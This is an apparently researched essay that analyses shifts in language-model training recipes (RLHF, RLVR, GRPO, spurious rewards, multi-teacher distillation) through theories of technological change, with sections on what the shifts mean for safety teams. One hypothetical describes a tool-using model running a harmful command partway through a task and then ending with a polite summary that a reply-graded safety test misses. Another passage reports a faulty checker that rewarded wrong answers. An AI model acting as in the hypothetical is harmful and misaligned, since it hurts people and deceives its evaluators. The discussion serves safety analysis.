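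Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

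If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight answers right in 43% of groups. Lambert lists seven projects that therefore screen problems beforehand, keeping roughly those the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

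The formula doesn't depend on whether the checker is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever answers the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

### Gains from random rewards

If a coin toss replaced the checker, all eight tosses would agree in only one group out of 128, so nearly every group would still change the model. But the advantages would average out to zero for both correct and wrong answers, so the model would probably drift without getting better.

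Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised in mathematics. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer that came in a box raised it by 13.8. The same false rewards did little for most models from the Llama and OLMo families and made some worse.

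Part of the explanation is the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code. Before this training, about 65% of its answers included code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training with false rewards, the share with code rose to 90% or more. Lambert, a co-author of the study, concludes in his Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to make them use code more. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole improvement. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% to 90% code would add only about 8 points, and going to 100% would add less than 12.

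In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of "clipping", GRPO's limit on how far a single update can move the model. Once a token's probability has grown by a set fraction, say 20%, the update stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore gain ten percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only a fifth of a point.

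Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo.

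Leaked questions probably explain much of the MATH-500 result, but they can't explain every gain. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report similar improvements in Llama and QwQ models. They also calculate that clipping alone is too weak to teach a model anything useful. In their account, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so rewards assigned by coin toss rarely go to wrong ones.

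*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that account on synthetic arithmetic problems. It compared two snapshots of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both snapshots trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so any difference had to come from the models. When the answers were ones the earlier snapshot had written, the later snapshot's score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%, while the earlier one's never finished above 9.5%.

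These figures come from the best of 16 runs, however, and the average gains were only 4.5 points for the later snapshot and 0.6 for the earlier one. Picking out the best run also requires marking its answers, which brings back the information that random rewards leave out. Still, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that a model's response to this training depends heavily on what it learned before, and most of these researchers could accept that.

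A training recipe can work on one model family and fail on another, which should worry anyone who copies a recipe without knowing why it works. Qwen had become the default model for RLVR research. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on other families, one that trains on the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single example, and with few exceptions the gains disappeared. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar split when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another of their cases, a faulty checker on arithmetic tasks rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

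Kuhn thought it normal for scientists to work from model solutions without knowing what makes them good ones. In physics that may do little harm, since nature is the same in every laboratory. But a training recipe starts from a particular pretrained model, so a team that copies only the algorithm leaves out an important part of the recipe. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in their critique of studies claiming gains in reasoning, argue that the trained model should at least outperform the original model given a better prompt, which requires no further training.

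### Specialists and mergers in 2026

Developers have already moved on from R1's recipe. Mixing mathematics, coding and agent tasks in one long run of reinforcement learning eventually makes a model better at one and worse at another. Many teams therefore train several specialist models and combine them.

The new method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, has three steps, according to Interconnects:

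1. Engineers train a separate "teacher" for each field, such as mathematics or web search, usually with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.
2. A general "student" model writes its own answers to problems from all the fields.
3. For each answer, the relevant teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

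The student gets feedback on every token this way, whereas a checker gives one number for a whole answer. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method with about six teachers, and DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) used more than ten. For MAI-Thinking-1, also from June, Microsoft instead trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning, which is closer to how R1 was trained.

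This may not be a new exemplar. The teachers themselves go through something like R1's recipe, so one could see the merger as an extra stage added to the old pattern. Part of its appeal is also organisational, since separate teams can build specialists at the same time. But Nvidia found that teachers from very different training pipelines didn't combine well.

Almost every part of InstructGPT's recipe has since become less central. Developers use few human demonstrations, machine-made data has probably replaced many human comparisons, and reward models are no longer the main training target. Timbers suspects that some of these changes owe more to fashion than to rigorous experiments, and points out that Nvidia kept a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and saw large gains from it.

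### Measuring the spread of a recipe

The criterion would be more useful if people could measure it. One way is to count copies. An observer would first write down the step that sets a recipe apart, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as the main stage after pretraining. The observer would then record how long another team took to publish a working copy, and what share of other developers' new models used the step a year later. Dates from Dotan and Milli, Interconnects and Lambert give a first impression:

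| Recipe | Published | Speed and spread |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | Nearly all ImageNet entries within two years |
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Llama 2 after 16 months; variants common into 2024 |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Open copy after 29 days; eight models from other developers on Lambert's list by December |
| Multi-teacher distillation | January 2026 | DeepSeek V4 after three months; two of the five other 2026 recipes that Interconnects reviews |

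By this measure R1-Zero is the strongest case among the language-model recipes. The numbers need careful interpretation, though. Lambert's list covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out anyone who tried the recipe and gave up, or never tried it. It also omits companies that keep their methods secret. Two of the 2026 recipes that lack multi-teacher distillation came out in January and February, too soon for their developers to have copied a January paper. How fast a recipe spreads also depends on how many teams can afford to train a model and how much the inventors publish.

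Small tricks can spread just as fast. In June 2025, the MiniMax-M1 paper showed that computing a model's last layer at higher numerical precision made reinforcement learning more stable. Lambert counts this fix among the field's lasting fundamentals, but nobody would call it a paradigm. The measure therefore needs another condition from Kuhn, that people must use the recipe on problems the original didn't solve. R1's recipe meets this condition because DeepSeek V3.2 extended the recipe from mathematics and code to tool use and agent tasks before the end of 2025.

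### What copying means for alignment methods

Safety teams can use this criterion mainly to estimate how long they have to prepare for a new training recipe. Ai2 released its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, ten months after R1. A safety team at a company that copies a published recipe has a similar amount of time to try its tests and monitors on the original model. A team at the company that invents the recipe doesn't get this time, and no team does if the inventor keeps the recipe secret, as OpenAI did with o1.

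Even a team with ten months to spare can't assume that a tool that works on the original model will work on copies of it, because the copies differ in details that matter for safety. Reasoning models used to slip into Chinese or French while reasoning. DeepSeek and Mistral added a reward for sticking to one language, which also makes the reasoning easier to read. A developer who copies R1 for its test scores has no strong reason to keep this reward. Many developers who trained on short mathematics problems also left out the KL penalty.

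The 2026 recipes raise a problem that earlier safety tests weren't designed for. One of MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers is a safety specialist. In such a scheme, the student learns from the safety teacher only on the answers that engineers send to it, and the other teachers correct the rest. A coding teacher that never learned to refuse dangerous requests could weaken the student's refusals in coding tasks. Nvidia's trouble with mismatched teachers suggests a further risk if a separate team builds the safety specialist with its own data and methods. A safety team can infer from the recipe's spread that it will soon have to deal with such models, but not whether refusals survive the merger.

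## How do students of technology define a break with the past?

Kuhn's criteria come from the history of science, and they fit engineering poorly. Rival scientific theories can disagree about what needs explaining. A technology, as *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) defines it, is a means to a particular end, so people can compare an old design and a new one on the same job. For example, makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers changed the basic layout four times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but according to *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), progress always meant finer patterns, more usable wafers and faster processing. The finest pattern went from 15–20 microns to less than half a micron, which supporters of any layout could check.

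Buyers who share the same measures can still disagree, because they may weigh them differently. One new layout, for example, gave more usable wafers but coarser patterns. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), adds that a technology can introduce a new measure to compete on. For instance, once computer disk drives held as much as a group of customers needed, their makers began to compete on physical size. These disagreements are as mild as those Dotan and Milli found in machine learning, so scholars of technology have mostly looked for breaks elsewhere.

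### Paradigms and trajectories

The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to technology in 1982. *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the STEPS Centre's summary of his paper, describes two explanations of technical change that were popular at the time. In the demand-pull view, firms adopt the available techniques that the market wants. The technology-push view leaves out economic activity. Dosi thought technical and economic factors interact, and he wanted to explain why engineers so often keep working in one direction for years.

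Dosi answered that they share a technological paradigm, which is a pattern for solving selected technical problems, built on selected scientific principles and materials. The paradigm includes a model of the product and a set of problems worth solving. For microprocessor designers, those problems include fitting more computing power on a chip and making its parts smaller. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm. Dosi also described an exclusion effect, in which engineers put so much effort into some directions that they become blind to others. Cimoli and Dosi later wrote that the idea of a paradigm largely overlaps with that of a "dominant design", the standard layout an industry settles on, such as the petrol car with a transmission and a frame.

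By this definition, RLHF and RLVR belong to the same paradigm, since both adjust large neural networks using the same mathematical principles and the same chips. The trajectory did change, from better predictions of people's ratings to more checkable tasks and longer reasoning. But Dosi offered no model for predicting a particular new paradigm, so his categories are better for describing a break than forecasting one.

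### Limits that theory predicts

The historian Edward Constant, who studied the origins of the jet engine, described a break that engineers can anticipate. Engineers sometimes replace a technology because it has failed, but they may also replace one that still works well because scientific theory implies that it will fail under future conditions, or that a very different system would do much better. Constant called this second case a presumptive anomaly.

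A propeller blade loses much of its efficiency as its tip approaches the speed of sound, which is about 300 metres per second at an altitude of ten kilometres. The tip moves forwards with the aircraft and round with the shaft, so its speed through the air is √(v² + (πnd)²), where v is the aircraft's speed, n the number of turns per second and d the propeller's diameter. If a propeller three metres across turns 1,400 times a minute, its rotation alone moves the tip at about 220 metres per second. The tip's speed through the air is then 266 metres per second when the aircraft flies at 540 km/h, and 333 metres per second at 900 km/h.

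Propeller aircraft were still getting faster when Frank Whittle filed his first patent for a jet engine in 1930. By the late 1930s, six teams in Germany, Britain and Hungary were trying to build one in response to a limit that propeller aircraft had not yet reached.

Some arguments about AI alignment have the same form. RLHF relies on people to recognise a good answer, so even if it works well today, it should begin to fail when models produce work that raters can't judge. Safety teams would like more warnings of this kind, but the jet's pioneers had unusually good theory to base theirs on. Dosi and Nelson quote the innovation scholar Keith Pavitt, who wrote in 1987 that theory is rarely strong enough to predict how a device will perform without costly prototypes and tests. Machine learning has no equivalent of the formula for a propeller's tip speed, so researchers can argue that models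 will exceed raters' ability to judge their work, but can't calculate which model will do so first.

### Whose skills lose their value?

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson defined breaks by their effect on people's skills. In a 1986 paper they divided major technological changes into competence-enhancing ones, which build on what established firms already know, and competence-destroying ones, which make that knowledge nearly useless. They studied the airline, Portland cement and minicomputer industries. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they expected competence-enhancing changes to strengthen the leading firms and discourage newcomers, and competence-destroying changes to attract newcomers and drive out more of the old firms.

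The evidence supported the basic hypotheses. New firms introduced the competence-destroying changes, and existing firms introduced the competence-enhancing ones. But the airline industry had no competence-destroying change, so the evidence for that half of the theory comes from two industries.

Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, returned to the cement and minicomputer industries with the further hypothesis that the first version of a breakthrough doesn't become the industry's standard design. The history of R1-Zero is at least compatible with this, since the models that followed it, including DeepSeek's own R1, mostly added other training stages.

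A change can destroy one group's competence and enhance another's. Jets made the skills of piston-engine specialists less valuable, but airlines' main skills, scheduling flights and selling tickets, kept their value. Henderson and Clark describe a subtler problem for established aircraft makers, which knew they would need expertise in jet engines but didn't foresee how a jet would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane. Their oversight helped Boeing become the industry's leader.

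The move to RLVR also affected some groups more than others. Engineers who had run the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF could reuse most of what they knew, while specialists in predicting human ratings had less to do. A safety team could lose more than either group if its tests and monitors stopped working.

Tushman and Anderson's distinction is nearly circular as a forecasting tool, though, because a competence-destroying change is defined as one that makes old skills and tools stop working, which is what the safety team wants to find out beforehand. The commercial consequences are also less certain than the theory implies. Danneels cites a study of office products and consumer durables in which established firms introduced about 75% of the radical innovations after the Second World War. An organisation with enough money and time can often replace the skills it has lost, so a safety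 team with early warning might do the same.

### Old parts in a new arrangement

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark wanted to explain why small technical changes sometimes ruin successful companies. Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors introduced smaller copiers in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one. It lost half its market share in that time, although the smaller copiers required little new science.

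Their explanation separates two kinds of knowledge. Component knowledge is about the individual parts of a product and the ideas behind them. Architectural knowledge is about how the parts work together. A change can affect either kind or both, which gives four types of innovation. Most of Henderson and Clark's examples concern a company that makes ceiling fans:

| | Ideas behind the parts stay the same | Ideas behind the parts change |
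|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts stay the same** | Incremental: a better fan blade | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one |
| **Links between parts change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

Henderson and Clark treat the differences between these four categories as matters of degree. They also say that a change in one part, such as in its size, often leads to an architectural innovation by creating new interactions with the other parts.

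Architectural knowledge is easy to overlook because engineers stop discussing it once an industry has a dominant design. By then it is part of their habits, such as which groups meet every week, which information people ignore, and which fix they try first. In the 1970s, for example, a car maker used its traditional methods to design a hood from a new high-strength steel that allowed thinner panels. In tests, the hood vibrated with the engine. The engineers then found that their methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why.

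A company can at least easily recognise a radical innovation. A fan company that has to make air conditioners knows it must hire people who understand compressors. If it has to make portable fans instead, its motor and blade designers will keep talking to each other as before, and may not realise they are discussing the wrong things until the product fails.

### Five generations of lithography machines

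Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the machines that print patterns on silicon wafers. These machines, called aligners, shine light through a patterned plate called a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating chemically, so the chipmaker can strip part of it away and leave the pattern behind. Making a chip may take twenty rounds of this process, and each layer must line up with the one below.

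The main ideas stayed the same throughout: a source of visible light, a way to focus the image, an optical alignment system, and a mechanism to hold the mask and wafer. Yet every new arrangement of these parts brought a new market leader. The shares below are based on total inflation-adjusted sales of each type of machine up to 1986. The last row covers only that machine's early years.

| Generation | Arrangement | Leader's share | Previous leader's share |
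|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

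Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, found it astonishing that no leader in one generation "figured prominently in the next". Canon was a partial exception, keeping a fifth of the sales of scanning machines. Nearly every leader invested heavily in the next generation and still did badly, so ignorance of the new technology wasn't the usual problem.

Kasper Instruments, a small and profitable company, had about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. Over the previous five years its designers had improved their machines' finest pattern from fifteen microns to five. Contact aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. In 1973 Kasper therefore introduced the first contact aligner that could also work with a gap between the two. Nearly half of the machines it sold from 1974 onwards had this feature, but customers rarely used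 it.

The fault was in the mechanism that set the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, this mechanism only separates them while the operator lines them up. The mask and wafer touch during the exposure, which keeps them parallel, so a slight inaccuracy in the mechanism does no harm. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer while the light is on. Whether it can do this depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified the old mechanism slightly and treated the job as a routine extension of its product line.

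When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed their wafer processing, which had usually been at fault with contact aligners. When Canon introduced its own proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of a Kasper machine. The team had judged it by the criteria Kasper used for its own products, which gave no weight to the gap mechanism, the part Canon had redesigned. Kasper's sales declined steadily until it left the industry in 1981.

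Later leaders made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of the stepper would improve, but missed how better lenses and coatings would work together. GCA, too, at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, few of its engineers were responsible for understanding what Nikon had done, because the company had organised them by component.

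This evidence has weaknesses. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, large-scale manufacturing and repeated changes of management. Danneels reports that Helfat and Lieberman explain Canon and Nikon's success by their earlier experience in optoelectronics. The two firms may have won partly because they knew more about some of the components, not only because they were free of old habits. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from one industry how much each contributed. But Canon and Nikon's experience doesn't explain why Kasper's own experts mistook the better machine for a copy.

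### From RLHF to RLVR

The same analysis works for a training recipe if we treat its algorithms and models as components and their interactions as links. Here, a policy-gradient update is a rule that makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and an episode is everything the model does before it receives a reward.

| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| **Components** | | |
| Network | Pretrained language model | The same |
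| Update | Policy gradient, such as PPO | Policy gradient, such as PPO or GRPO |
| Penalty for drift | KL divergence from a reference model | The same at first; some teams later dropped it |
| **Links** | | |
| Source of reward | A model that predicts people's ratings | A program that checks the result |
| Length of episode | Usually one reply | Long reasoning, and later tasks with many steps |
| Role of written reasoning | Part of the reply that raters judge | Working that a check on the final answer ignores |
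| Access to tools | Usually none during training | None in early mathematics training; later code, search and other tools |

The change is largely architectural because most of the components are old and most of the links between them are new. Raschka describes RLVR as RLHF with one expensive part removed, which is accurate about the components. Kasper's engineers were likewise right that Canon's aligner had the same components as theirs.

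The penalty for drift resembles Kasper's gap mechanism, because an old setting can behave very differently in the new arrangement. The penalty is β times the divergence summed over every token in an answer. Suppose β is 0.01 and the new model diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 per token. A 300-token reply has a divergence of 3 and a penalty of 0.03, which is small beside a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the divergence is 100 and the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward. Engineers can average the penalty over the tokens or drop it, but first they have to notice that longer episodes have changed its effect.

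Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team sends a model harmful requests and grades its replies. A simple chatbot can do little besides reply. If the same network can also run code, it might do the damage with a command halfway through the task and finish with a polite summary. The test would still produce a score, and the team might not notice that it now covered only a small part of the model's behaviour. Every component is familiar, but the link between the reply and the harm has changed. Only evidence can show whether real tests have failed this way, but the example shows how a change that leaves so much the same could make them miss harm.

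The checking program is the hardest item to classify. It replaces a learned judge with fixed rules, much as a digital dial replaced an analogue one, so one could fairly call RLVR a modular innovation. That classification would be convincing if engineers had changed only the judge. Tulu 3 came close to this, but R1 moved further from the old arrangement, and agent training goes further still.

GCA's experience may also be relevant to how companies organise safety work. Many alignment methods have their own specialists, for instance in refusals, monitoring or interpretability. A company could employ all these specialists and still have nobody responsible for checking how longer episodes affect a monitor, or how tools affect a refusal test.

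### Sorting changes before the outcome is known

It is much easier to call a change architectural after the leading firm has failed. Henderson and Clark collected sales and research costs for every development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people, most of whom already knew which machines had won. These people may have remembered the gap mechanism as crucial because Kasper lost.

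Danneels made this objection to Clayton Christensen's related theory of "disruptive technology", in which a new product at first performs too poorly for most customers, improves in a small market and eventually displaces the established product. Danneels points out that all of Christensen's case studies concerned technologies that succeeded. Others, such as the Iridium satellite phone, looked disruptive and failed. Danneels also cites the management scholar Jay Barney, who suggested that some firms may have chosen the right technology by luck, and that researchers then invented reasons for their success.

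An invented example shows why it matters to count the changes that broke nothing. Suppose ten changes in AI training broke alignment tools, and eight of them were architectural. Suppose another thirty changes broke nothing, and twenty-four of those were architectural. Then a quarter of all architectural changes broke a tool (8 out of 32), and so did a quarter of the others (2 out of 8). Knowing that a change was architectural would not help predict whether it broke a tool, even though eight of the ten that did were architectural.

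Loose definitions make the problem worse. Danneels mentions a review of sixteen studies of technological change that shared no criteria for classifying technologies. Christensen et al. complained in *Disruptive Innovation* (2018) that people still widely misunderstood the theory's core concepts more than twenty years after its publication. A category that experts apply inconsistently to past technologies is unlikely to help a safety team with next year's model.

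Danneels proposes several remedies. Researchers could follow every technology that came out of a field such as genetics, whether or not it succeeded. They could adapt forecasting methods such as the Delphi technique, which combines estimates from a panel of experts. They could also compare the resources a firm has with those a new technology requires. The typesetting company Mergenthaler Linotype kept its lead through three changes of technology because it owned a library of fonts that customers still wanted. Similarly, a safety team's collection of dangerous requests might remain useful after its method of grading the replies has stopped working.

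Henderson and Clark's grid is easier to adapt to this purpose than Tushman and Anderson's distinction, because a team can fill in most of it from a training plan. The team can tell from the plan that episodes will be longer or that the model will have a web browser, without knowing whether any tool has failed. To make the grid a fair test, the team would settle its list of components and links before training starts and write down which tools it expects to fail. It would do this for every change, including dull ones such as MiniMax's switch to higher numerical precision. People who hadn't seen the results would then sort the changes into the grid.

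It is hard to choose the list of components and links. Someone who counts the source of reward as a component will see RLVR as more modular than someone who counts it as a link, and a team could redraw the boundaries afterwards to fit whatever happened. Kasper's engineers based their list on years of work with contact aligners and left out the accuracy of the gap.

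## How can we tell which training signal dominates?

In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake. Learning from unlabelled data was the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has since become a "load-bearing component" of the leading models. If so, the main source of feedback may have changed, which is the third of the five criteria. But a load-bearing part can be small, and LeCun's cake leaves open what the size of a slice measures. There are at least four possibilities:

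- **Computing power:** the share of training computation that goes into learning from a signal.
- **Information:** the number of bits the signal supplies.
- **Weights:** how far learning from the signal moves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **Behaviour:** how much of what the finished model does would be different without the signal.

### Computing power

Reinforcement learning made up a small fraction of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported that AI companies still spent little on it compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that spending on the two had become about equal. By January 2026, the companies were concentrating on scaling up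 reinforcement learning, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

At least one model has since used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed this about its Composer 1.5 model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (May 2026). Digital Applied, a vendor, concludes that the same is now true at the leading labs. One coding model is weak evidence for that, since a specialised product has more use for reinforcement learning than a general assistant does, and most labs don't publish the figures.

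Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether we count operations or chip time. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, if reinforcement learning performs a third of the operations, it takes half of the chip time.

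Counting is even harder when a recipe uses several teachers, because reinforcement learning's share is much smaller if we count only the student's own training than if we include the teachers' training.

Even an exact share would measure effort rather than effect, since developers also pay for the GRPO groups that teach the model nothing.

### Information

Measured in bits, reinforcement learning hardly registers. If a model passes a check with probability p, the result carries on average

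H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. A result that was easy to predict carries less. Dividing by the length of an attempt, here 10,000 tokens, gives the information per token:

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 |

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. The philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already knows how common each token is needs about 11, and one that can also use the context needs perhaps 3, which is Ord's estimate for most of pretraining. That is 30,000 times the best case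 for reinforcement learning in the table. On agent tasks, where an attempt may run to a million tokens, the ratio rises to about three million.

The total amounts of information are just as unequal. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training (10,400 steps, 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question). At one bit each, that is two-thirds of a megabyte. Ord's rough figures for GPT-4, 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, give nearly four terabytes.

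Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. Much of what pretraining teaches is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model by adjusting very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model's 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the network. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Some of the gain may come from the test conditions, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the model before this training in a different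 set-up. But across six mathematics benchmarks, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the reward makes it easy to separate what matters in a solution from what doesn't. A model that imitates a written solution has to learn its phrasing and layout along with its mathematics, because nothing marks which parts made it correct. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions of its own. Training repeatedly reinforces features that the correct ones share, while accidental differences in wording tend to cancel out. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting text, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task.

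Selecting an existing behavior also takes less information than building a new one. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of about a million existing options. A pretrained model can already respond in many ways, so a small amount of feedback can change which of them it uses. The same amount would be far too little to teach a model a language from scratch.

Ord guesses that the missing bits will show up as a lack of breadth. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a narrow skill, but DeepMind's game-playing research produced an agent that was superhuman at Go and couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If Ord is right, reinforcement learning should dominate on the tasks developers train for and matter much less elsewhere.

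In the newest recipes, which use multi-teacher distillation, the student gets information-rich feedback on every token in its final stage, but its teachers learned much of their specialist skill from sparse rewards. Counting the bits of feedback in that last stage therefore doesn't show where the student's skills originally came from.

### Weights

In 2025 several groups studied what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In two further experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues froze the weights that reinforcement learning had left unchanged and repeated the training. This produced almost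 exactly the same model as before, and it did at least as well on every test they ran.

Direct preference optimisation, an earlier method than RLVR, left 81.4% of the smaller Tulu 3 model's weights unchanged, close to the 86% that RLVR left unchanged in R1-Zero. The number of changed weights therefore doesn't show that a new signal has replaced human preferences as the dominant one.

The number also depends on how the computer stores the weights. The usual 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that rounding hides any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 appears unchanged unless a step moves it by about 0.002. Reinforcement learning steps are usually smaller. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of a 30-billion-parameter model's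 full-precision weights were the same after an update.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, had already corrected the earlier figures with a check designed for the 16-bit format. They found that 36–92% of weights stayed the same, a wider range that starts much lower. They don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because the updates followed a pattern. In five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the visible changes repeatedly occurred in the same places. In one typical set of weights, 58% of those that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The starting model seems to determine much of where new training visibly changes the weights.

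The number of weights that training changes is a poor guide to behaviour, since a slight change to all of them could matter less than a large change to a few. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead measured how far the model's answers had moved, using the KL divergence that also appears in the training objective. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, sometimes by imitation and sometimes by reinforcement learning, then tested its older skills. These barely declined with reinforcement learning, but with imitation the model often learned the new task at their expense.

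The divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot, accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a simpler experiment with images. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generates itself, so among the many ways of doing a task, it tends to settle on one close to the model's existing behavior. They tested this in the image experiment by building a set of correct labels as close as possible to the starting model's outputs. A model trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

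This is mildly good news for safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a model can stay fairly close to its starting point even when the objective doesn't penalize moving away from it. But they tested knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding, not whether the model still refused dangerous requests, and their training runs were small.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

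The debate about behaviour has mostly been over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

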